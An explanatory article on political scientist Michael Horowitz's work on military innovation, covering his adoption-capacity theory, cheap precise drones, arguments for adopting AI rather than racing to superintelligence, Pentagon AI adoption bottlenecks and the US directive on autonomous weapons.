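# Michael Horowitz at the Council on Foreign Relations: military AI, autonomous weapons and Pentagon adoption

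## Horowitz's career and his account of how military technology spreads

Michael C. Horowitz is an American political scientist who studies how armed forces adopt new technology and how that shifts the balance of power between states. He is the Richard Perry Professor at the University of Pennsylvania, where he also directs Perry World House, a centre for global affairs. His book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) offers a theory of why some ways of fighting spread quickly from one military to another while others hardly spread at all. He has since applied the theory to drones and artificial intelligence (AI), and much of his advice to the US military is based on it.

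Horowitz has worked in the Pentagon twice. The first time was on a fellowship from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, according to CFR's profile *Michael C. Horowitz*. He was deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024, by the dates in WestExec's *Michael Horowitz*, and helped rewrite US policy on autonomous weapons during that time. He is now CFR's senior fellow for technology and innovation, and CFR also lists him as director of its Defense and National Security Program on the page for its podcast *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*.

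It is less clear when he joined CFR. Its welcome notice, *CFR Welcomes Michael C. Horowitz as Senior Fellow*, is undated and gives him a slightly different title, senior fellow for defense technology and innovation. The only government experience it mentions is earlier work for the undersecretary of defense for policy. CFR is unlikely to have left out a post as deputy assistant secretary, so he probably joined before 2022, left for the Pentagon and came back. By December 2024 he was signing articles as a CFR senior fellow.

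Horowitz is also a senior advisor at WestExec, a consultancy, and much of his published advice concerns what the Pentagon should buy and from what kind of company. His WestExec profile names no clients, so readers cannot tell whether any of them would gain from that advice. He is also a commissioner on the global commission attached to REAIM, the summit series on responsible military AI, according to Doha Forum's *Prof. Michael C. Horowitz*. In that role he helps draft norms for a field he also assesses as a scholar.

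A large language model is a general-purpose AI model trained mainly on text, such as Claude or GPT. An AI decision-support system is software that gathers information and recommends targets or courses of action to people; it is not itself a weapon. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most of the drones in this section are not autonomous weapons by that definition, because a person flies them or they follow a preset route.

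### Adoption-capacity theory

In the book, Horowitz studies major military innovations, large changes in how leading militaries fight that let them turn resources into power more efficiently. These changes involve more than hardware; carrier warfare, for example, requires pilots, deck crews, escorts and a doctrine for using them, as well as the aircraft carrier itself. Each innovation has a "demonstration point", when other states can first see what it does. For nuclear weapons, that was Hiroshima. Every other state must then adopt the innovation, find a counter to it, ally against the state that has it, ally with that state (which political scientists call bandwagoning), or stay neutral.

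How a state responds to a military innovation depends largely on the innovation's financial intensity and the organisational capital needed to adopt it. Financial intensity is the money an innovation demands, chiefly the price of each unit, and it falls when the technology also has a civilian market. Organisational capital is harder to measure. The *Book Review* in the student-run Yale Review of International Studies (YRIS) quotes Horowitz calling it a "virtual stockpile of change assets", by which he means the doctrine, education and training that a force can redirect when war changes. He estimates it from how broadly an organisation defines its job (the US Marine Corps more broadly than the Army), how much it spends on experiments, and how long it has been since a regime change or defeat in a major war disrupted it. An old, narrowly focused force that has not lost a war for decades therefore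 has little organisational capital.

The more money or organisational capital an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads and the fewer states attempt it. A state that tries succeeds only if it has more of both than the innovation requires. Expensive innovations tend to entrench states that are already rich, while cheap ones threaten them. When an innovation requires deep reorganisation, the first state to manage it gains a long lead. Established powers are the most likely to fail because their senior officers made their careers in the old way of fighting.

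Horowitz tested this on four cases, which YRIS and Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* both summarise:

| Innovation | Money required | Organisational change required | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Most navies dropped out, sided with the United States or bought weapons to counter carriers |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | The gap between major powers and the rest widened; many capable states relied on US protection instead |
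| Battleships | Medium | Medium | Germany, with no old fleet to abandon, gained on Britain |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it; the older Provisional IRA and ETA did not |

The carrier case shows how money and organisation interact. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was also the world's best battleship navy and saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch planes to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and worked out that a carrier could be a mobile airfield with striking power of its own. Even after they had shown this, carriers were very hard to copy. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018 China had been working on carrier operations for some twenty years and was only beginning to get good at them. Most states were better off buying submarines and anti-ship missiles,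 or relying on the US fleet for protection.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

Horowitz applied his theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an article for the Texas National Security Review, but acknowledged that AI does not fit neatly into a theory about finished innovations. He compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, as an enabler that can steer a vehicle, sort through drone video or help a commander run a battle. He did not think any military had yet reorganised itself around AI. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, the host asked what test result would convince him that AI was the next stealth bomber or nuclear weapon. Horowitz said that was the wrong way to think about AI, since it is not "a specific widget".

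In the 2018 article he asked instead where militarily useful algorithms would come from. If they came mostly from commercial firms, they would spread fast, as railways did in the nineteenth century, and no country would keep its lead for long. Militaries with weapons of similar quality might then compete on numbers again. If the important algorithms were ones with no civilian counterpart, such as software that manages a whole battle at machine speed, they would be harder to copy, and the United States and China could pull ahead of everyone else. Computing power complicated both cases. Training an advanced algorithm takes a lot of hardware, which shuts out poorer countries, but he expected the finished software to run on much less and to spread easily.

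He also expected militaries to adopt AI fastest where it did not threaten anyone's status. On this view, Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage by algorithm, was easier to accept than a stealthy combat drone flying from carriers. The Navy had a demonstrator for such a drone, the X-47B, but chose to fund a refuelling drone that would support piloted jets. Horowitz thought that decision might come to look like "the canary in the coal mine".

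Eight years later the commercial scenario looks closer to what happened. Paul Scharre (2026), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, writes in Foreign Affairs that Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months. US forces used large language models inside the Maven system to prioritise targets in the 2026 war with Iran, and Scharre expects China's military to have equally capable models within months. Horowitz's 2018 view that most of the hardware burden falls on training has dated. Scharre treats computing power as essential for using the best models at scale, so he wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. They agree on the larger point that the military that first absorbs a tool gains more than the country that first builds it. Horowitz told ChinaTalk he worried that American companies would make the breakthroughs while the US government lagged in adopting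 them.

### Precise mass

Adoption-capacity theory fits cheap drones better than it fits AI in general. Horowitz calls what these drones have brought about "precise mass", meaning large numbers of weapons that are both inexpensive and accurate. In *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There* (2026), he traces it to commercial manufacturing, advances in AI and autonomy, and the spread of precision guidance. These weapons have a low unit cost and rely on commercial technology, and under the theory both factors speed diffusion and erode the lead of rich states.

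For decades, until the components became cheap, few countries could copy the American ability to find distant targets and hit them precisely. In *Stealth and Scale*, Horowitz and Joshua Schwartz (2024) explain that this took satellites, aircraft, guided munitions and highly trained people, all working together. They compiled data on the sophistication of national arsenals in eight technologies, from submarines to satellites, and found a strong US advantage since at least the late 1980s. Their statistical analysis suggests that the size of this lead discouraged some rivals from competing in kind.

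Ukraine is their main example. It ranks about 135th in the world in GDP per head, yet by late 2024 it could build four million drones a year and was reportedly losing ten thousand a month. They compare these figures with the roughly 300,000 military aircraft the United States built in all of the Second World War. The comparison is loose, because many of Ukraine's drones are closer to a guided grenade than to a bomber.

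Cost per hit is a better measure. Russia has fired thousands of Iranian-designed Shahed-136 drones, which fly into their targets and explode, and Ukraine has shot down a high proportion of them. Horowitz and Schwartz argue that a success rate of 10 or 20 percent is affordable. Scharre prices a Shahed at $35,000, so each hit would cost between $175,000 and $350,000 at those rates. An American air-launched standoff missile costs up to $2 million. Its warhead is far bigger, so a hit from it is worth more, but many Shaheds can fail before a hit costs as much as the missile.

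The war between the United States and Iran, from February 28 to April 8, 2026, added evidence both for and against Horowitz's account. By Scharre's count, US forces carried out over 13,000 strikes, and Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Defenders sometimes fired a $4 million Patriot interceptor at a single Shahed drone that cost less than a hundredth as much, and the United States used up about half its Patriots. Scharre does not report how many Iranian weapons got through, so the hit rate can't be calculated from his totals. Missiles caused the costliest American losses he describes, which were the loss of a $300 million E-3 radar plane and damage to five refuelling aircraft. Horowitz counts cheap, accurate missiles as precise mass too, but these losses are not evidence that drones alone can do such damage.

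Early in the war, the United States also fielded the Low-Cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, which American engineers had reverse-engineered from the enemy's Shahed drone. Horowitz calls it the US military's first precise mass system. The admiral commanding US forces in the region described it as indispensable, but that endorsement is weak evidence of how often the weapon hit its targets.

### The proposal for the Navy

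In May 2026 Horowitz applied the argument to the US Navy and listed what it should buy. The fleet had 291 ships. The Navy had told Congress it needed 381, and the Congressional Budget Office expected the fleet to fall to 283 in 2027. The big shipyards could not close the gap. They were building 1.2 Virginia-class submarines a year, when the Navy required two, plus one of the larger Columbia class.

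His answer is for the Navy to buy what he calls medium autonomous warships, up to 190 feet long and 500 tons, which yacht yards could build instead. His model is the *Defiant*, a 180-foot test vessel that costs about $25 million before weapons and mission equipment. In an earlier Navy programme for a larger drone ship, the cost of the first boat had reached $500 million. Horowitz blames the requirement that a crew be able to live aboard, which meant including bunks, kitchens and heating. A ship of the *Defiant*'s size could carry eight missile tubes, and a larger version could carry sixteen. Congress has appropriated $2.1 billion for vessels of this class. That would buy 84 ships at the *Defiant*'s price, without weapons or mission equipment, but the price of a test vessel is an unreliable guide to the cost of producing armed ships in quantity.

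He also asks for small explosive drone boats for use in the Taiwan Strait, and for cheaper missiles. The Navy plans to buy about 4,500 low-cost missiles by 2031 for $1.6 billion, or under $400,000 each. The price is higher in its 2027 request, which seeks $156 million for 353 missiles, or about $442,000 each.

Horowitz sees no sense in putting crews at high risk to serve as a tripwire, though critics might say that a ship without sailors deters nobody because an enemy can sink it without killing Americans. He replies that ships unsuited to fighting China will not deter China either. He concedes that, despite the Navy's earlier experiments with drone ships, more work is needed before such vessels can be trusted under jamming, loss of GPS and cyberattack, and he would start them in safer waters. He thinks the main barrier is the Navy's attachment to large ships and to its established ways of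 buying them.

### Do cheap weapons replace expensive ones?

Horowitz and Schwartz argue that expensive weapons such as submarines and stealth aircraft keep their value, because an enemy cannot use precise weapons, however many it has, against something it cannot find. Cheap weapons can also overwhelm a defence so that a few expensive ones reach the main target. Horowitz and Schwartz want the Pentagon to buy both kinds, and they reject the idea that cheap drones are a stopgap until American factories recover.

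Part of the case for numbers is mathematical. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, draws on models including Lanchester's laws, which are equations for attrition in battle. In the best-known version, a force's strength is proportional to the quality of each unit but to the square of the number of units. A side outnumbered two to one therefore needs weapons four times as effective to break even. The result holds only if every unit can find and fire at the enemy, which jamming or concealment can prevent. Horowitz and Schwartz make the same exception for submarines.

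The attacker's cost advantage is not permanent either. Scharre cites a new interceptor, the Merops, that costs around $15,000, which is cheaper than a $35,000 Shahed. Some recent estimates put the Shahed at only $7,000, however, in which case the attacker still has the advantage. The balance depends on both prices, which are changing, and on whether the United States can make the cheap interceptors in quantity.

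*Ghost in the Machine* (2025), in the Texas National Security Review, raises a different doubt, arguing that Western militaries have convinced themselves they will win with more machines and fewer people, and that wars for survival between technological equals escalate until only large numbers of humans can settle them. Ukraine gives this some support, since it still needs infantry even with four million drones a year. But the objection applies more to enthusiasts for robotic war than to Horowitz, who says that combined arms remain key to success.

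The evidence favours buying both autonomous and traditional ships if the budget allows. Horowitz wrote in 2026 that a growing defence budget eases the trade-off between them. If the budget shrinks, the Navy will have to choose, and large surface ships look like the weakest candidates for funding, since he calls even aircraft carriers "profoundly vulnerable" to China's sensors and missiles.

Scharre is more pessimistic than Horowitz about American power. He writes that the United States has no discernible advantage left in emerging technologies and will not be able to gain one, whereas Horowitz still considers undersea superiority the Navy's key advantage. Scharre points out that Iran's government survived 13,000 strikes, but this is weak evidence about drones because air campaigns often fail to bring governments down. He also cites research by Stephen Biddle, who found that the technology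 gap between opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 averaged under three years. If rough parity is normal in war, losing a technological lead is less of a catastrophe than Scharre's tone implies, and skill in using weapons matters more, as Horowitz argues. The same issue, Foreign Affairs' *Who Will Win The Next War?* (2026), also included a less alarmed essay by Dennis Blair, "The Mirage of China's Military Edge".

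### Prediction or hindsight?

The most serious criticism of adoption-capacity theory is that it may only explain adoption after the fact. The YRIS reviewer complains that Horowitz never properly defines organisational capital, which invites the circular argument that a military had the capacity to adopt because it adopted. Age is also a doubtful proxy for it, since an organisation may have lasted because it adapts well. Horowitz conceded in 2018 that the related idea of organisational culture has a similar problem, because it can be hard to tell whether a force can adopt a technology until it has tried.

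Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli challenged Horowitz's evidence in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, part of a 2015 exchange with him. Horowitz had examined 233 terrorist groups, 41 of which adopted suicide bombing, and found that older groups were less likely to do so. Gilli and Gilli object that he counted a group's age from its founding to 2006 whether or not it still existed, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted a year was recorded as 23 years old. They add that 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and may have formed in order to use such methods. Their main objection is that he treated every group that did not adopt suicide bombing as unable to do so. When they added a measure of motive, the number of armoured vehicles in the enemy's army, the theory's key variable lost statistical significance in seven of nine models.

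Horowitz answered that what mattered was whether a group began before or after suicide bombing first appeared in the early 1980s, and that armoured vehicles have little to do with attacks on buses and police stations. His critics say he had no reply on the difference between unwilling and unable. But their criticism is limited to terrorism. They call the book a cornerstone of the field, and they found in their own research that organisational obstacles do slow the spread of drone warfare.

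The same ambiguity applies to drones today. Scharre reports that Ukraine makes four million a year while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. Replicator, a Pentagon programme of 2023 meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, produced hundreds. Horowitz, who was a Pentagon official when it began, had called it "an excellent start". Adoption-capacity theory can explain the shortfall by the rigidity of an old and dominant military. But Ukraine is fighting for its existence and the United States is not, and that alone might account for much of the difference. Scharre notes that the Pentagon was slow for years to buy armoured vehicles against roadside bombs in Iraq, until Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them a priority in 2007; it then fielded 10,000 in about eighteen months. The age and habits of the US military can hardly have changed in that time, but its leadership wanted the vehicles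 much more than before.

In the theory's favour, Horowitz made one important prediction early. In 2018, four years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he wrote that AI could help bring quantity back into warfare through large numbers of cheap networked systems, and that leading militaries would find this hard to accept. He hedged on timing and did not say who would move first. The US Army now aims to produce at least a million drones by 2028. Scharre says this will take substantial and consistent funding to build an industrial base that does not yet exist at significant scale. Adoption-capacity theory predicts that the Army will gain little from the drones if it leaves its units, training and promotions unchanged.

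## Adopting AI now or racing to superintelligence

Horowitz thinks adopting a technology matters more than inventing it first, and he applies this to national AI policy as well as to weapons. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human cognition in every area, though researchers dispute the definition. Superintelligence usually means AI well beyond that level. Some technologists and politicians believe that the first country to build such a system will gain a lead that no rival can overcome. In 2024 the bipartisan US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project so that the United States would build one first.

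Horowitz and his frequent co-author Lauren Kahn argued against racing to superintelligence in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, published in Foreign Affairs in September 2025. They wrote that superintelligence was probably not imminent and that Washington should treat its AI competition with China as "a marathon, not a sprint", with the main goal of getting practical AI into use quickly.

### The argument for adoption

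Horowitz and Kahn begin by pointing out that the race to AGI has no clear finish line. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, compared his company's work to the Manhattan Project in July 2025, then said in August that AGI was "not a useful concept". If nobody can agree on what AGI is, they argue, any policy built around reaching it is "inherently dubious". That is a good reason not to make AGI an official target, but a weaker reason to doubt that AGI matters, since a country could gain a great deal from a system able to do most scientific work, whatever people called it.

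They rely more heavily on history. Alessandro Volta's battery of 1799 came almost ninety years before Nikola Tesla's work on alternating current, and most homes didn't have a power outlet until many years after that. Thousands of people and firms contributed, and none of them captured the world market or stopped the others from innovating. Germany didn't even keep its lead in the combustion engine. Nikolaus Otto built his engine there in 1876, but perhaps the most prominent early carmaker was Ford, an American company that got ahead through its production methods.

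They recommend that Washington train public employees of all kinds to use AI and teach them how people come to overtrust it. They say it should also modernise data that agencies have stored separately for decades, acquire more computing power, and probably spend billions of dollars on procurement over the next few years, especially at the Pentagon. They expect gains even in mundane areas such as logistics, maintenance and acquisition paperwork. They compare the United States with China, whose AI Plus Initiative aims for widespread adoption in particular industries by 2027.

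They also hope that government can show companies how to get AI past the trial stage, and they cite three figures on how often companies fail: more than 80 percent of AI projects deliver no results, 88 percent of pilots never reach production, and companies will scrap 40 percent of their AI agent deployments by 2027. These figures are weak evidence. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the first to "some estimates" and the second to unnamed industry surveys, while the third is only a forecast by the IT company Gartner. Dropping a pilot can also be a sensible decision if the tool doesn't work.

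Horowitz and Kahn think Washington should keep planning for AGI. They note that research funding, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and new power infrastructure will speed up the development of both advanced and everyday AI systems. They object only to pursuing AGI at the expense of near-term adoption.

### The argument for racing

One weakness of the comparison with electricity is that AI can increasingly do research on itself. *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which CFR published in January 2026, included both views among the outlooks for the year by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues. Chris McGuire, CFR's senior fellow for China and emerging technologies, wrote that the world could be entering an "AI takeoff", in which capabilities advance fast enough to transform economies and national security. Anthropic's chief executive had said that its Claude models were writing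 the "vast majority" of the code for new Claude models. McGuire put the American lead over Chinese companies at seven months and credited US export controls on chips with helping to create it.

The value of a seven-month lead depends on how fast AI improves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), a METR paper, estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, a rival seven months behind would have a time horizon of about seven hours. After another year at the same pace, the figures would be roughly 270 hours and 70. The ratio would be the same, but the leader could hand whole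 projects to its models while the rival still had to divide projects into smaller tasks and supervise them. If the leader also used its better models to speed up its own research, the ratio would grow too.

Slow adoption might not hurt the leader much in such a contest. McGuire expects military and intelligence agencies to use AI to find vulnerabilities and plan multi-step operations, and a small cyber unit could do that without the Army having to retrain. Horowitz's own theory allows for this, as his nuclear weapons case showed. Even a general-purpose technology can have a few decisive uses that require little organisational change.

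Experts disagree about whether only a few developers will be able to build frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey of more than 350 people published in July 2026, asked who would be able to build them in 2035. Forty-six percent expected only two or three actors, and 54 percent expected dozens of states and other groups. Only a tenth gave answers near the middle. Even a lead that ended before 2035 would be enough for McGuire's case if the leader could turn it into a military or economic advantage before others caught up.

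### How the 2025 forecast has aged

Horowitz and Kahn wrote in 2025 that the best large language models still had many of their 2022 weaknesses, including shallow reasoning, brittle generalisation, hallucinations, and a lack of long-term memory, continual learning and genuine awareness of their own thinking.

The charge that AI reasons shallowly has held up worst. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Time horizons have also lengthened, by McGuire's figures from two minutes to nearly five hours in the two years to November 2025. METR's 27-hour estimate came a year later and used harder tasks.

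Other items on the list have held up better. Hallucinations persist, and AI agents remain inconsistent enough to worry military users. METR's measure is compatible with that, because a model can meet its 50 percent threshold on a task and still fail half the time. Neither the time horizons nor the mathematics directly tests whether a model can keep learning on the job.

Horowitz and Kahn wrote that superintelligence was unlikely to be imminent and, more boldly, that AI competition would more likely "span a generation than just a few more years". The first claim still stands, since no system yet outperforms people at everything, but a generation now looks too long to plan on. McGuire wrote that if the trend held, AI would carry out week-long projects on its own during 2026. Models have reached 27 hours on METR's tasks, a little over three working days. That is short of a week, but he was much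 closer than anyone who expected ordinary incremental progress. METR's tasks are largely software, and progress on them may not carry over to a battlefield.

Horowitz still held this view in January 2026, when he wrote in the same CFR outlook that "we are unlikely to witness so-called AI superintelligence" that year. He again compared AI to electricity and proposed "adoption" as the AI word of the year. His June 2026 commentary on national security AI policy gives no new estimate. Others shared his scepticism as late as November 2026, when *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) called claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse spurious and argued that reckless construction of computing capacity was the bigger threat.

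### The Pentagon's difficulty with scale

Horowitz developed his critique of the Pentagon with Radha Iyengar Plumb, who used to run its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). They co-wrote *What America Gets Wrong About the AI Race* (2025) for Foreign Affairs. That August, when the Pentagon moved CDAO out of its top leadership and into the research and development organisation, they warned in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025) that the armed forces would take the move as a sign that AI was still an experiment.

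They describe a "scaling trap", in which successful trials go no further. One cause is that the Pentagon treats proven tools as research projects, which leaves them to the normal, slow administrative and budget process. Another is that some officials delay because they misunderstand existing safeguards and wrongly believe that speed conflicts with responsible use. Staff cuts make this worse, since the Pentagon could end up with too few people for its current way of working and without the software it needs to change.

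Plumb and Horowitz want the Pentagon to keep AI leadership at a senior level and deploy tools widely once they are proven. They point to Combined Joint All Domain Command and Control as a model. Operators, technologists and senior leaders developed the programme together to help operations centres process and act on large amounts of data. It reached a minimum working capability in eighteen months and was deployed globally six months later. CDAO, Plumb's former office, led the work, so she is partly judging its record.

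In January 2026 Horowitz still saw "a lot more flash than bang" at the Pentagon. He wanted more money for AI close to the battlefield and for the testing that gives people confidence in it. Congress had already provided billions of dollars, and he thought the department's leaders needed to remove the obstacles they had created and spend it.

Office use then grew quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of Pentagon personnel using commercial AI tools rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million by June. By August the department's own platform had 1.7 million active users, over 42 percent of the defence population, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026). Those users had built 100,000 custom AI agents. The platform had debuted 54 days after the order to launch it.

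These numbers are evidence against the warning that demoting CDAO would slow adoption, at least for desk work. They don't show whether the work is any good, which Fortune described as an open question. They also don't bear on Horowitz's January complaint, because he had already acknowledged the push to give the workforce frontier models and was asking for investment closer to the fighting.

President Trump's national security memorandum on AI, NSPM-11, was issued on June 5, 2026, and replaced a Biden-era memo. It directs agencies to speed up AI adoption and requires them to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict government use. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* assessed the memo in separately signed parts by Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, CFR's senior fellow for AI and a former National Security Agency official. Nguyen focused on the government's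 dependence on technology it cannot build itself. He wanted Congress to write the memo's main safeguards into law and fund independent testing.

Horowitz saw more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admitted, and he welcomed the emphasis on holding commanders accountable for how they use AI. This time he identified trust as the barrier, because he doubted that people would believe this White House would follow its own rules. He urged Congress to watch national security uses of AI closely. He also asked how the United States would benefit from losing the talent and technology of Anthropic, which was disputing contract terms with the Pentagon.

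An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that software for recognising objects in images had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude to the Maven targeting system raised it to 5,000. A dispute with one supplier can therefore set back adoption that has already happened. The increase also supports McGuire's argument, because much of it came from putting a better model into a system the military already used.

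### Eight bottlenecks

The Maven figures appear in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, is otherwise cautious about how far military AI has spread. He groups the obstacles under eight headings, uses autonomous drones as the test case, and considers which obstacles would give way in an all-out war with a power such as China.

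| Bottleneck | Example from drones | In an all-out war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that can run on small devices perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as assistants to helicopter pilots | Persists early on, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator, the programme for cheap autonomous systems, had no budget line of its own | Speeds up quickly |
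| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | The United States depends on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | The worst shortages remain |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout drone helicopter first flew about a year after its 2012 contract but won clearance only in 2019 | Speeds up, but some minimum of reliability stays |
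| Integration | Replicator brought units new drones without new doctrine | Remains difficult |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan could wait up to an hour for permission to fire | Shortens, but commanders keep authority over force |

Steckler's most detailed case is the Army's pairing of drones with Apache helicopters. A task force tried it in Iraq in 2006, and a commander told him that mission success rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army tried to make such pairings routine with an ageing drone, the Shadow. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches could handle, and busy pilots had to deal with its faults in mid-flight. Some units deployed without their Shadows, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. Steckler's squadron won an award as the top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

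This case complicates the advice from Plumb and Horowitz to "push the go button". The Army adopted the Shadow, then spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars on it because officers had reason to report success and few ways to report failure. Office AI could have a similar problem even if many people use it. Steckler's remedies include letting people report anonymously that a system does not work and being willing to drop failures quickly.

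He would also keep some of the obstacles. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut its operational testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. Steckler argues that soldiers will not use equipment they do not trust, so cutting testing can slow adoption. Horowitz's call for testing money is consistent with that argument.

Because the study draws on interviews and Steckler's own experience, it can't show how much each obstacle contributes. He also starts partly from Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, so the study applies the theory more than it independently tests it. Still, it records specific delays that better models alone would not have prevented. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis in Yemen, a warship captain put off installing an AI software update for fear of relying on it in combat.

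### Can the case for adoption survive fast progress?

Horowitz's forecast about superintelligence and his argument for adoption support each other, but they are separate claims. If powerful AI is decades away, adopting existing AI is clearly a better use of effort than racing to superintelligence. If powerful AI is close, adoption could still decide who benefits, provided that armed forces take much longer to reorganise than laboratories take to improve their models. METR's doubling time of a few months and the Army's decade with the Shadow suggest that they do.

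Better AI might shrink the gap by doing some of the work of adoption. It can already draft contracts, and it could write the software that connects old systems to new ones. Ukraine shows that useful autonomy can spread cheaply. Steckler cites a guidance module that costs $300 per drone, and a finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. But Ukraine still trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and no model can by itself supply missing batteries or decide for a commander that a strike is lawful. The argument for adoption is therefore strongest for weapons and large forces, and weakest for cyber operations and intelligence analysis, where a small team with the best model could do a great deal.

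Former Pentagon official Colin Kahl and his co-author Jim Mitre take a middle position in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. They count at least five races with China, including developing the best AI and integrating it into national security organisations. They think reaching the frontier first is not enough to win. This view fits the evidence better than a choice between adopting AI now and racing to superintelligence, but it is less helpful to an official with a fixed budget.

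It is also unclear whether China is ahead in military adoption. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may be years ahead in deploying AI at scale, but its examples are factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Adam Segal, another contributor to CFR's January outlook, warned that the spread of AI inside China is harder to measure than the country's AI breakthroughs.

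In practice, the two camps want many of the same things. Private companies pay for most of the race to the frontier, and McGuire expected US cloud providers to spend $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Training civil servants and cleaning up Pentagon data would take little away from that spending. McGuire wants tight controls on chip exports to China, and Horowitz predicted in January that looser controls would help Chinese companies compete at the frontier.

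Computing power is the most likely source of conflict, since developers need it to train new models and the military needs it to run the ones it has. DefenseScoop describes a shortage of computing power as a major bottleneck that could limit how widely the armed forces use AI. The Pentagon has asked for $4.2 billion to build its own AI infrastructure, but Congress had not approved the request when Steckler published in August 2026. He expects construction to take years even with the money.

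## Autonomous weapons and the role of human judgment

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, signed Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Horowitz's office rewrote it, and the new version took effect in January 2023. Horowitz has since defended the new version, so he is partly judging his own work. Kahn, who often writes about it with him, was an adviser in the same part of the Pentagon.

Breaking Defense reported that the rewritten directive added no major new limits on autonomous weapons, though it grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flow chart, a list of ethical principles and a working group to advise on reviews. Horowitz had said beforehand that the original approach "remains sound".

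### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning an operator can stop them before they do unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A drone sent to destroy one column of tanks can therefore be semi-autonomous, but it is autonomous if sent to find any tank of a given model.

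Both kinds of weapon must pass realistic tests against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. Testers look for unexpected behaviour and check that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for input. The directive allows some risk of hitting the wrong target, as long as that risk stays acceptable.

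The Pentagon's operational testing office does much of this work, overseeing the standards and judging whether major weapons meet them. The office lost most of its staff in cuts in May 2025, though the requirements it enforces have not changed. That same month, Horowitz cited the Pentagon's rigorous testing as a reason to trust autonomous weapons.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, when troops start using the weapon in operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the Pentagon's research chief for the first and its acquisition chief for the second. Before development, they check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. They also check for a test plan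 and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look at the test results, operator training and a full legal review. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions or targets later change substantially.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, though not from testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or mass attacks
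- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on deployment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The autonomous weapons on this list may select only equipment as targets. An autonomous weapon that selects people must go through both reviews, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives them because of urgent military need.

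Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say whether any weapon had passed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

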